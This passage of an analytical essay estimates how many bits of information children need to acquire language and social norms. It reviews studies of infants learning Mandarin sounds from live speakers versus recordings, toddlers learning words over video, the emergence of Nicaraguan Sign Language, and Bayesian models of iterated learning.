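Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the best guess. They would take 2 million bits with 100 dimensions at half a bit each, and 40 million with 500 dimensions at 2 bits each. The total therefore depends mostly on a model of meaning, and Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge that no theory of meaning is generally accepted.

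The blog post *How much information is in a language?* praises the question but rejects this model's answer. It calls it naive to think that meanings exist in the head before their words. That may be true of "red" or "water", but many other meanings could not exist without language. This is a good objection to the theory of innate concepts, but it weakens the lower bound less, because a child who has to construct a meaning presumably needs more information than one who only has to match it to a word. The post also doubts that every meaning fits into such a simple space, where "girl" would be little more than female and not adult. Finally, it points out that the estimate leaves out the information needed to specify the dimensions themselves. Someone who knows that a word scores high on dimension 47 still has to know what dimension 47 is. If specifying each of the 300 dimensions took 10,000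 bits, that would add 3 million bits, but nobody knows the real figure.

Other errors make the estimate too high. The calculation treats the dimensions as independent, although living things are more likely to move. It also treats every word as a separate problem, but a child who knows "violin" and "cello" has probably already learned much of what "viola" means.

Much of the total may also have little to do with English. The Sector's *1.5 megabytes of information needed before talking* reports that Piantadosi doubted that bilingual people store twice as much, because the meaning of a word like "mother" is similar across languages. The inequality for culture described earlier counts only what a mind contains about which culture the child grew up in, so a concept that people everywhere share adds nothing. If Tsvi is right that children mostly get labels, not concepts, from others, the lower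 bound for word meanings is closer to what other people supply. That bound plus the best guess for word forms is just under a million bits, a thirteenth of the published total.

The small figure for syntax has attracted attention because linguists have argued for decades over whether children are born knowing some grammar. Young (2019), in *Researchers calculate acquiring a language requires learning 1.5 megabytes of data*, infers that innate knowledge of syntax wouldn't be especially helpful, since acquiring it is relatively undemanding. That doesn't follow, because a small amount of information can still be hard to acquire. A password of 100 random bits is short but practically impossible to guess. Mollica and Piantadosi note that 697 bits pick out one system from about 10²¹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. How hard it is for a child to learn the right system depends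 on how much evidence about grammar the child gets and how well the child can use it.

*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) estimates how many years a learner would need to adopt the rule for each of 17 grammatical constructions. It divides the number of examples the learner would need by the number a person encounters in a year. However, most of the constructions were too rare in recordings of speech to children, so the frequencies came from 385 million words of American English, nine-tenths of it written. The estimates also depend on the assumed size of the child's original grammar.

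### Comparing 1,900 bits a day with what a child hears

For a child to learn 1,900 bits a day, their surroundings must supply at least that many. Researchers have estimated how many words children hear, partly to decide how much text a language model should get for a fair comparison with a child. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) cites estimates of 600 to 3,000 words an hour, depending on social class and on whether they include speech that isn't addressed to the child. At the highest rate, a child who listens for 12 hours a day hears 36,000 words a day, or about 39 million in three years. This agrees with *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), which gives an approximate upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by the age of three.

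Estimates of the information in a word depend on how it is measured. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 1 bit per letter and five letters per word, which gives 5 bits per word. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech in 17 languages carries information at a similar rate, about 39 bits a second, because faster languages put less information into each syllable. Multiplying that rate by the 0.4 seconds per word that *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes gives about 16 bits per word.

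Taking the high figures for both,

36,000 words × 15.6 bits ≈ 560,000 bits a day,

which is almost 300 times the best guess. Taking low figures for both, with 600 words an hour, 8 hours of listening and 5 bits per word, gives 24,000 bits a day, which is still about 13 times the best guess.

So the best guess is possible, but so is almost any other answer. Mollica and Piantadosi's upper bound of 6,204 bits a day fits easily, as does an estimate of word meanings twice theirs. The comparison therefore cannot show whether 100 dimensions or 500 is the better choice, or whether concepts are innate.

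The figure of 5 bits per word also measures the wrong uncertainty, that of someone who already knows English and is predicting the next word. When a father says that lunch is ready, most of those bits are about lunch. The information his words give the child about English is the difference between how surprising they are to the child and how surprising they would be to an adult. That difference may be a small part of the total, but the total is larger for the child because the child is more uncertain than the adult. A child who could recognise 50 phonemes but had no idea which to expect would need about 23 bits for a word of four phonemes, so even 560,000 bits a day isn't a true upper limit for such a child.

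People also learn language through senses other than hearing. Seeing an accordion, for example, helps someone learn what the word means. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, but that people perceive and remember only about 10 of them. At that rate, someone who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is about 0.04 per cent of that, so this limit is also too loose to test their estimate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes the 10-bit figure as contested.

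The figure of 1,900 bits a day is also an average, and children learn at uneven rates. Frank analysed parents' repeated reports of the words used by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, and found that children learned more from each additional word they heard as they grew older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank suggests that faster processing and the use of words already known could explain this, and that changes in how caregivers interact with children might contribute. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it fits a model to vocabulary growth without changing the children's experience.

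### Whether norms and values could be counted

The same method would work for norms if someone could list the alternatives. In a toy example with invented numbers, a culture has 1,000 norms about things like greeting people, sharing food and teasing, and each norm is one of 1,000 equally likely alternatives. Learning one norm takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so learning all of them takes about 10,000 bits, or about 1.5 bits a day over 18 years.

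The total depends on the list of alternatives. If each norm only says whether something is allowed or forbidden, there are two alternatives and the total is 1,000 bits. If each norm also specifies who may do it, to whom, and on what occasions, there might be a million alternatives, and the total is about 20,000 bits. The total also depends on what the child expects beforehand. If there are 1,000 alternatives, but innate drives make the child expect the correct one with a probability of 90 per cent, the uncertainty is about 1.5 bits per norm, or 1,500 bits in all. A child with these drives has less to learn than one without them, even though both would know the same norms as adults.

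Zheng and Meister do similar arithmetic for an artist who paints cityscapes from memory after a helicopter flight. If he draws 1,000 buildings correctly and each has one of 1,000 styles, he has remembered 10,000 bits. This count leaves out everything else about the buildings. They also discuss kittens raised in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired as a result. Because the kittens moved their heads, they saw about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, so by this count they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from the stripes. Counting every changed connection would give a far larger number.

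For some activities, the task determines which differences count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key changes the text but pressing the same key harder does not. Norms have no such rule, because how hard a child teases a cousin may matter, and people from different families may disagree about how hard is too hard. There is also no agreed list of the norms a child could have learned instead. Mollica and Piantadosi ran into this problem within language and left out pragmatics, the knowledge of what people mean beyond their literal words, because nobody has defined the alternatives well enough. Their estimate of 12.5 million bits therefore excludes much of what a child needs to understand teasing, such as knowing that "nice catch" is a joke when someone drops a ball.

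Kolmogorov complexity needs no list of alternatives, but it requires an exact description of someone's values, and nobody has one. Byrnes attempts this kind of measurement by guessing the length of the innate reward circuitry, but his guess leaves out the values that people develop from that circuitry.

Very simple evaluations can be measured in bits. Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, used people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant 12,787 English words are. Splitting the words into a more pleasant half and a less pleasant half gives 1 bit per word, or 12,787 bits if every word is independent. Three equal groups would give about 20,000 bits. The calculation is possible because Louwerse chose the categories, which are very coarse. Someone could know that "hug" is pleasant without knowing whom it is acceptable to hug.

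Even if researchers agreed on the total number of bits, the total wouldn't show which of them, if any, a child could learn only from someone who responds. In Mollica and Piantadosi's formula, D stands for everything the child has observed, including conversation, books, overheard speech and the sight of an accordion. One child may learn "ibex" by pointing at the animal and getting an answer, and another from a picture book. If they end up knowing the same thing about the word, the formula gives both the same number of bits.

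Louwerse does separate one source from the rest by measuring how much the way people use words reveals about whether those words are pleasant. The method classed each word as pleasant or unpleasant according to whether its use in a large body of text was more like that of "positive" or "negative". This removed 0.097 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. For 30 words with extreme ratings, such as "joy" and "slavery", it removed 0.82. The first figure probably understates how much information text contains, because the method is crude and many of the words are close to neutral. A further test started with known ratings for some words and used text to help extend them to others. Text helped most when about 15 per cent of the words had known ratings.

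Louwerse describes the known words as grounded, meaning that the learner has connected them to something outside language. A child could ground "hot" by touching a stove, or by reaching for it and hearing a parent shout. Only the second way involves another person. To find out whether that person matters, an experimenter has to give children the same speech with and without someone who responds to them.

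## Infants taught Mandarin by a person or by a recording

Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at this for sounds that their own language does not distinguish. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin at nine months would reverse this decline in American infants, and whether the Mandarin had to come from a person in the room.

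The first experiment included 32 infants from homes where people spoke only English. Sixteen of them, chosen at random, heard Mandarin in 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. In each session, a native speaker read from children's books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15. Four speakers took turns, all using child-directed speech, which is higher in pitch than ordinary speech and exaggerates the differences between sounds. One to three infants sat on a blanket about three feet from the speaker, who made frequent eye contact and used their names. Their mothers were in the room but did not interact with them. These infants heard an average of about 33,000 Mandarin syllables each over the four weeks. The other 16 infants had the same kind of sessions in English.

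The test used two Mandarin consonants that sound to an English speaker roughly like "ch" and "sh". The researchers synthesised two syllables, one with each consonant, that differed only in how long the consonant took to reach full loudness, about 30 milliseconds in one and about 100 in the other. Each infant heard one syllable repeatedly. If the syllable changed to the other one and the infant turned towards the loudspeaker, a mechanical toy played a drum or cymbals. The syllable stayed the same on about half of the 30 trials. The score is the average of the percentage of changes the infant noticed and the percentage of unchanged trials on which the infant did not turn, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

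The Mandarin group scored 65.7 per cent and the English group 56.7 per cent. The two groups did equally well on the English sounds "ra" and "la", so the Mandarin group was not simply better at the task. Its Mandarin score also did not differ significantly from that of infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. The infants took the test between 2 and 12 days after their last session, and those who waited longer did no worse.

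In the second experiment, 32 other infants heard Mandarin from DVDs. Half watched and listened, and half only listened. On the DVDs, the same four speakers used the same books and toys, filmed from where an infant would have sat.

| Group | Began | Finished | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 16 | 10 | 33,120 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 16 | 11 | none | 3.59 | 56.7% |
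| Mandarin video | 16 | 15 | 49,866 | 2.79 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin sound only | 16 | 13 | 49,866 | 1.48 | No better than live English |

The recordings contained about 50% more speech than the live sessions, and about 3,500 examples of the two test syllables compared with about 2,150. Yet neither group taught by recording did better than infants who had heard no Mandarin, and both did significantly worse than the infants taught Mandarin in person.

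The groups were small for such an influential result. Judging from the averages and their standard errors, the advantage of live Mandarin over live English was somewhere between 2 and 16 percentage points. Only 21 of the 32 infants completed the first experiment, compared with 28 of 32 in the second. If the infants who dropped out of the live Mandarin sessions were the ones who enjoyed them least, the ten who remained may have been unusually attentive. That wouldn't explain their lead over the English group, which lost almost as many, but it could explain part of their lead over the infants who had recordings. Kuhl and colleagues also randomized infants only within each experiment, so they did not randomly assign infants to a person or a DVD.

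### Why a person might make a difference

Kuhl (2007) proposed in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* that social engagement controls whether infants learn from speech. On this hypothesis, infants are very good at finding patterns in sound, but in natural settings they apply this ability mainly to people who engage with them. This would keep them from wasting effort on sounds like birdcalls and slamming doors. Kuhl also reported brain recordings from the first experiment, made between 8 and 33 days after the infants' last session. Infants in the live Mandarin group still showed different responses to the two syllables, but infants in the English group did not.

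The gate cannot apply to all recorded speech. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* (Hadley, Rost and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Maye, Werker and Gerken, who played six-month-olds a range of sounds running from "d" to "t". Infants who heard mostly sounds near the two ends of the range could later tell the ends apart, while those who heard mostly sounds from the middle could not. The infants listened for about two minutes, and nobody interacted with them. Kuhl accepts such results and limits her hypothesis to natural speech, in which an infant hears thousands of different syllables from several speakers and nobody singles out the sounds that matter.

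Kuhl offers two explanations for the effect of a live speaker. One is that a person's presence makes infants more attentive and aroused, so the infants take in and remember more. Infants in the live sessions watched the door before the speaker arrived and were excited when the speaker came in, while infants who got recordings did neither. The other is that a live speaker provides more usable information. When a speaker looks at a toy train while naming it, an infant who follows the speaker's gaze can connect the word to the train. This may help the infant work out where the word begins and ends, and so notice its sounds. The glance is also visible on video, but Kuhl thinks it is harder to follow there.

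The attention scores only partly fit the first explanation. Infants paid more attention to people than to recordings, and Kuhl cites another study in which only the more attentive ten-month-olds learned a sound distinction from recorded syllables. But the infants who watched the DVD scored nearly twice as high for attention as those who only heard it, and learned no more. The scores are also a poor measure of listening, because observers rated where the infants looked, and those who only heard the soundtrack had nothing to look at.

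In *Do the Eyes Have It?*, Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021) reviewed 77 papers on the role of gaze in infants' language learning. They found considerable evidence that infants learn more about objects, and connect words to them more readily, when an adult's gaze guides them. Far fewer studies had examined whether gaze helps infants process speech sounds, as it would have to in the Mandarin experiment. They conclude that gaze probably works by raising attention, arousal and memory, and does so more than simple cues such as movement, but few studies have compared the two directly. If they are right, Kuhl's two explanations overlap. One study in the review also suggests that the infant's own attention matters more than sharing it. How long nine-month-olds kept their attention on an object predicted their later vocabulary, whether or not the parent was attending to it too. When the infant's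 attention was brief, looking at the object together did not predict later vocabulary.

Another possibility is that infants need contingent responses, which depend on what the infant does. The live speakers could smile back at an infant or wait for one who had turned away, but the DVD could not. Kuhl left open whether such responses would be enough without a person physically present, and suggested testing this with a tutor on a live television link or with a robot. Some evidence from birds suggests that they might be enough. Young zebra finches normally need to see an adult bird to learn its song, but blindfolded ones can learn if they interact with it by pecking and grooming. They can also learn from a recording if they play it to themselves by pressing a key. The key responds to what they do without adding any information about song to the recording.

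### Replies that come at the right time

In an experiment that Kuhl describes, Goldstein, King and West varied the timing of mothers' responses to their infants' babbling. They asked half of the mothers to smile, move closer and touch their infants as soon as the infants made a sound. The other mothers did the same, but only when an experimenter told them to, at moments that matched the sounds of an infant in the first group. The infants who got timely reactions made more sounds, and those sounds were more like adult speech. Since both groups of mothers gave the same reactions, a general increase in affection or stimulation cannot explain this result.

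*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) describes a later experiment on what the mothers said. When nine-month-olds babbled, their mothers answered either with a clear vowel or with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard vowels began to use more such vowels, and infants who heard words produced more syllables made of a consonant and a vowel. Infants did not adopt their mothers' patterns when the replies were not timed to the babbling, so they used the information in what they heard only when it followed their own sounds.

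The babbling result is only indirect evidence about how infants learn Mandarin sounds. Terrace and colleagues note that the infants could probably already make all the sounds they babbled, so the replies may have changed only how often they made them. A reply could also reward an infant for babbling, but the infants in the Mandarin experiment had to learn to distinguish sounds they heard, whether or not they made any themselves. More direct evidence comes from nine-month-olds who had 12 sessions with Spanish speakers. According to Terrace and colleagues, the infants who engaged more with the speakers became better at telling Spanish sounds apart. But this is a correlation, and infants who are good at learning sounds may also find the sessions more interesting.

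When an adult responds to a child with words, the response can give information as well as encouragement. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek (2024) report in *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* that mothers in 11 countries mostly answered their children within two seconds. In an experiment they review, toddlers between 14 and 23 months learned an object's name better when an adult named what they were already attending to than when the adult drew their attention to something else. If a parent says "ibex" while the child is looking at one, the child has fewer possible meanings to consider.

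Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe a programme that taught caregivers of 12-month-olds to notice what interested the child and talk about it. Among poorer families, the children of trained caregivers were on average four months ahead in vocabulary at 18 months. This is stronger evidence that responsiveness helps than the many correlations between parents' responsiveness and early talking, which could partly reflect the parents' genes or the child's own talkativeness. However, the training may also have led parents to talk more, so responsiveness may not explain the whole gain.

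### A responsive speaker on a screen

In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) ran a version of the test that Kuhl had proposed, though with toddlers learning words. They separated a speaker's physical presence from her responsiveness, which usually go together. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script. When responsive, she used the child's name, made eye contact, and paused if the child became distracted. When unresponsive, she looked up and smiled at fixed times and kept talking whatever the child did. The study included 176 toddlers, with 22 from each age group in each condition.

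The speaker put one unfamiliar object into an opaque bucket and another into a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket and said "modi" four times, in sentences such as "I see a modi!" The child could see only the object in the bin and had to use the speaker's gaze to work out that she meant the hidden one. Someone else then held out the two objects and asked for the modi. Children were asked four times, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

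| Speaker | Score at 24 months | Score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

At 30 months, children learned the word from a speaker in the room whether or not she responded to them. At 24 months, only the group with a responsive speaker in the room scored reliably above chance. Neither age group scored reliably above chance with a speaker on screen. Troseth and colleagues conclude that responsiveness alone does not make up for the speaker being on screen.

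The younger children's scores did not differ reliably between conditions, so the experiment doesn't establish that they learned more from the responsive speaker than from the unresponsive one. The study is also too small to show that older children learned nothing from the responsive speaker on screen. Given the spread of their scores, their true average could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.2, and the top of that range is as high as the score for a speaker in the room.

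Looking time does not explain the pattern. The 24-month-olds watched about 96 per cent of the demonstration when it was on screen and between 82 and 88 per cent when it was in the room. (The article's averages show this, although its text states the opposite.) Children who watched for longer did not choose the right object more often. A toddler can evidently look at a screen without treating what happens on it as relevant to the objects in the room.

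Experience with video chat may change that. In an earlier study, a woman on a live video link spent five minutes chatting with 24-month-olds and their parents and playing "Simon Says". The children then used what she told them to find a hidden object about as well as children who were told in person. Other researchers have found that toddlers learn words over video chat, but under easier conditions. The speakers repeated each word 12 or 18 times, and the children either held copies of the objects or took the test on the screen. Troseth and colleagues collected their data before video chat was common, and nearly all of the children regularly watched television, where nobody on screen answers them. Children who have grown up with video chat may react differently.

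### Company that cannot teach the lesson

If a live speaker helps by raising arousal, someone who knows no Mandarin should help too. Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl tested this by reusing the Mandarin videos, showing them to some infants alone and to others in pairs. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that brain responses pointed to better learning in the paired infants. The researchers propose that a social partner increases arousal, which in turn increases learning.

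Another nine-month-old can't explain Mandarin or deliberately help by looking at the toy the speaker is naming. So this result supports Kuhl's first explanation, at least for sounds, and shows that the person who makes an infant more receptive doesn't have to be the one teaching. It also raises a problem for the original comparison, because some infants in the live Mandarin sessions had one or two others beside them. If the infants with recordings watched alone, the other babies may have caused some of the effect that Kuhl and colleagues attributed to the speaker.

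In *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* (Friendly, Rendall and Trainor, 2013), infants also heard sounds from a recording while a person kept them company, although the study wasn't designed to separate the two. Between 6 and 12 months of age, infants get worse at telling monkeys apart by their voices. For two weeks, 24 infants of about 11 and a half months listened twice a day to a recorded story containing the calls of four rhesus monkeys, while a parent turned the pages of a picture book and kept them interested. Afterwards they distinguished the voices of new monkeys much better than untrained infants of the same age. The parents could not make these calls, so every example came from the recording. But every infant heard it with a parent, so the study can't show how much the company helped.

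Friendly and colleagues also cite two findings against a general need for interaction. Infants of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos in which women introduced themselves by name. Infants of 12 months regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after hearing them on a CD at home. Researchers had told the parents not to draw attention to the music, but Friendly and colleagues point out that it may have been playing while parents and infants interacted. The face study is harder to reconcile with such a need. Infants may need interaction only to learn from natural speech, as Kuhl suggests, or daily videos over three weeks may be enough when 12 sessions over four weeks are not.

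Parents can also make commercial videos more useful. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, a review of young children's media use, concludes that programmes such as *Baby Einstein* can help toddlers only if the toddlers watch repeatedly and a parent comments on what is happening. But a parent who comments, unlike another infant, also gives the child new information about the words.

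Older children may learn better with friendly company, even when that company cannot respond to them. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) showed 44 preschoolers animated videos of a classroom with either a friendly or an unfriendly group of children, and taught them new words. The friendly group supported word learning. Because the videos were one-way recordings, this effect of social content should not count as evidence that contingent responses help children learn.

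### Information that infants received but did not use

The Mandarin recordings contained the information the infants needed for the test. Suppose a child is equally likely to be in a community whose language distinguishes the two consonants or in one whose language does not. Learning which community it is provides 1 bit of information. A listener who sorted 3,500 examples by how quickly they grow loud could find that they form two clusters, and so get that bit almost with certainty. The infants who heard the recordings showed no sign of having it. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which sets only an upper limit on how much information can pass from the senses to the mind. The infants who heard the recordings were far below that limit, and the infants in the live sessions learned more from fewer examples.

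What an infant learns from a signal therefore depends on more than what the signal contains. This supports the claim that a learner needs particular machinery, but not the claim that a static corpus lacks the information. If infants have a mechanism that lets them learn speech sounds from people but not from recordings, a machine without that mechanism may not need a person to learn the same sounds. Kuhl and colleagues cite computer models that learned phonetic categories from speech, and learned them better from child-directed speech than from speech between adults.

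The lesson may be different for norms. When a child learns what teasing is acceptable, other people's reactions are the information, and a recording lacks reactions to anything that only this child would have said. A speaker's smile doesn't change which consonants Mandarin distinguishes, so an infant's failure to learn them from a DVD shows only that reactions can also matter by making the child attend to information that was already there.

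The comparison with a DVD also leaves some doubt about whether both groups of infants received the same information. The recordings had a flat image and contained more syllables than the live sessions, although Kuhl in 2007 called the material exactly the same. The recorded speakers were talking to a camera, so they could not use an infant's name at the right moment or say the word for a toy that an infant had just reached for.

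In a stricter control, one infant would interact with a Mandarin speaker over live video, and a second infant would watch, on an identical screen, a recording of exactly what the first had seen and heard. The speaker would respond only to the first infant. Directed information, a measure of how much one sequence influences another over time, would therefore be above zero from the first infant to the speaker and zero from the second. De Felice and colleagues used a comparison of this kind with adults, and the live learners remembered more.

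If only the infants with the live link learned, the speaker's responses to them would have made the difference, but it would still be unclear how. A speaker who waits for an infant to look up keeps the infant interested and also ensures that the infant is listening when she speaks. She might also name whatever the infant reached for, which would give that infant more information than the one watching the replay. To separate these possibilities, the speaker could say the same Mandarin words in the same order to every infant and respond only with smiles and pauses. If infants still learned more from the live link than from its replay, the responses would have helped without adding any information about Mandarin to the words.

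If both groups learned, the original DVDs may have failed because the speakers had nobody to talk to. If neither group learned, infants may need a person in the room, or more practice with screens, before the speaker's responses can help them.

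## Deaf children in Nicaragua and the sign language they created

The infants in the Mandarin experiment were learning an existing language, but before the 1970s most deaf children in Nicaragua had none available to learn. They could not hear Spanish, and the country had no established sign language. They also rarely met one another, because most families kept them at home and the few schools and clinics took only small numbers.

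This changed when a special school in Managua expanded in the late 1970s. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, date the expansion to 1977 and report about 50 deaf pupils at first and more than 200 by 1981, when a vocational school had also opened. Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024), in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, put the founding in 1974 and the growth a little later. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. The pupils gestured to one another between lessons and, as they grew older, at weekends. Their gestures developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which about 800 deaf people used by 2004. Each year's new pupils learned it from older pupils, not from adults, and changed it as they learned.

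### Rolling down a hill

Senghas and colleagues reconstructed the changes by comparing people who had joined at different times, assuming that adults still sign much as they did when they were young. They studied 30 deaf signers, all of whom had started by the age of six. Ten were founders, who joined before 1984, ten joined between 1984 and 1993, and ten joined after that. The researchers also filmed ten hearing Nicaraguans telling the same story in Spanish, and analysed only their hand gestures because a deaf child could see that part of the conversation.

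The story came from a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep street. The cat's movement has a manner (rolling) and a path (downwards), which happen together. A gesture can show both in one hand movement. Languages usually express them with separate elements, as English does in "rolling down".

| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence |
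|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Founders (before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Arrived 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Arrived after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some expressions did both, so a row can add to more than 100 per cent. The signs looked much like the hearing people's gestures, but no hearing person put manner and path in sequence, so the children cannot have copied the sequences from them. But the groups were small, and the article reports reliable differences in sequencing only between the hearing people and the later arrivals, not between the founders and the later arrivals.

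Sequencing makes some sentences ambiguous, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that the cat rolled down or that it rolled and then went down. Some signers avoided this by repeating a sign, as in "roll descend roll". Senghas and colleagues recorded 15 examples of this pattern, from signers in all three deaf groups but from none of the hearing people. Signers can also put such a unit inside another, as in "waddle, roll descend roll, waddle". Nesting lets them make an unlimited number of sentences from a limited set of signs.

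The founders were adolescents by the mid-1980s and never fully adopted the changes that younger children made. Senghas and Coppola (2001) had also concluded, in *Children Creating Language*, a study of how signers used space for grammar, that the systematic patterns arose among the youngest children. Senghas and colleagues infer that children can break up and recombine signs in a way adolescents cannot. But the founders in the 2004 study had also started young, so their age at the start cannot explain why they sequenced less. Unlike the founders, the later arrivals had older children around them who already signed.

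Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, disputes that the sequences reveal a universal preference. Mature sign languages such as American Sign Language usually express manner and path in one movement, which signers build from smaller parts according to rules. Getz therefore expects Nicaraguan signers to return to single movements, but ones built in this way, and sees the slight rise from 32 to 38 per cent as a possible start of that return. Senghas and colleagues had noted that children learning American Sign Language also start by splitting complex verbs into sequences, even though the adults around them do not. Children may therefore prefer sequences even if mature languages do not keep them.

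### Deaf children without other signers

A deaf child whose family doesn't sign will often invent gestures to communicate with them, a system researchers call home sign. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow compared the home sign of deaf preschoolers in the United States and China. As Elliot reports in the University of Chicago's magazine, most of their sentences had two gestures, but all the children produced some longer ones, of up to 13. They typically put the object before the verb, unlike speakers of English or Mandarin, so "boy hit" probably meant that someone had hit the boy. The similarity between the two groups is striking because Chinese parents gesture far more than American parents when they talk to their children. Even if the children didn't learn this order from other people, they did take some conventional gestures from their mothers.

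Home sign remains more limited than a full language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports a study in which Turkish homesigning children expressed manner and path in one movement for about half of the events, and path alone for about 35 per cent. Homesigners also use a mixed form, in which they add a separate sign for manner or path to a movement that combines both. Brentari and colleagues describe this form as most common among the founders of Nicaraguan Sign Language and rare among later arrivals. According to Getz, most of the founders' single movements were part of this mixed form. The 73 per cent in the table therefore understates how far the founders had gone towards separating manner from path.

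Comparing homesigners with the founders helps show what a community adds. Neither group had a language to learn from. But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* explains that the founders had one another, while homesigners use their gestures with hearing people who never use them among themselves. Later arrivals had both signing companions and an existing language. Brentari and colleagues compared four people from each group, using 630 descriptions of objects such as pens and marbles on a table. Later arrivals were more likely than founders or homesigners to spread a description over several verbs. This suggests that having a language to learn from mattered as well as companions, though twelve people are too few to settle the question.

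Seeing other people interact may not be enough for some kinds of social understanding either. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* argues that adult homesigners who have no language do not learn just from watching people that others can hold false beliefs. Watching others for decades is something like watching a very long video, except that the person has also taken part in daily life.

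The Nicaraguan case shows that a community can develop linguistic structure that was absent from the input its members received. Researchers disagree about the source of this structure. Senghas and colleagues attribute it to children's tendency to break wholes into parts and put the parts in order, and they reject theories in which cultural transmission alone produced it. The similarity between the home signs of American and Chinese children supports their view. But isolated children have not developed a full language, so interaction must contribute something.

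Among other things, a signing community provides agreement on which signs to use. Many gestures could stand for a cat, and once a group of children settles on one, a newcomer has to learn which. That is new information, and part of it may come from chance. If every such community would sign the manner and path of a movement in sequence, the sequencing would carry no information about which community a signer grew up in. A learner can also create structure by computation, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

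### What survives a chain of learners

A preference too weak to create a language in one childhood might still shape one over several generations, because each generation learns from people who were once learners themselves. Linguists call this process iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where it leads when every learner updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

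P(h|d) = P(d|h) · P(h) / P(d).

Here h is a possible language and d is what the learner observes. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives that language before observing anything. P(h|d) is the probability the learner gives it afterwards, and P(d) is the overall probability of the observation. In the simplest version, the learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, so a language with a probability of 80 per cent has an 80 per cent chance of being chosen.

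Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible sign languages. Users of the sequencing language put manner and path in sequence 90 per cent of the time, and users of the layering language express them in one movement 90 per cent of the time. Every child starts with a prior of 0.7 for sequencing and 0.3 for layering, sees a single description from one adult, and adopts a language. A child who sees a sequence gives the sequencing language a probability of

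0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95.

A child who sees a single movement gives the sequencing language a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.21. An adult who uses the sequencing language produces a sequence nine times out of ten, so the child keeps that language with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.88. If the adult uses the layering language, the child switches to sequencing with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or about 0.28.

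Each child then becomes the adult who teaches the next. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the first adult's language and the latest learner's, assuming the first adult was equally likely to use either language.

| Learners since the first adult | Chance of sequencing if the first adult sequenced | Chance of sequencing if the first adult layered | Information about the first adult (bits) |
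|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 81% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 72% | 65% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 0.00003 |

The gap between the two chances shrinks by a factor of about 0.6 with each learner (0.88 − 0.28), and the information soon shrinks by about 0.6 squared, or 0.36. After ten learners, almost nothing about the first adult's language remains. The long-run share of sequencing, s, is the one that a further generation leaves unchanged:

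s = 0.88s + 0.28(1 − s), which gives s = 0.7.

This is the learners' prior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same holds for any number of languages and any amount of data. If adults use languages in proportion to the prior, children encounter each possible observation as often as the prior leads them to expect. Averaged over those observations, the children's updated probabilities still equal the prior. The proof assumes that all learners share one prior and know how often speakers depart from their language's usual form. It also requires that learners can move from any language to any other over enough generations. If adults never made errors and the two languages had no sentences in common, whichever language came first would last forever.

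In Nicaragua, sequencing rose from 27 to 78 per cent and then levelled off at 73. A shared prior of about three quarters would produce such a plateau, but so would other processes, and with ten signers in a group the levelling off could be chance. Even if a prior did explain it, that prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish point out that a prior covers everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including limits on memory and what the learner already knows from other domains.

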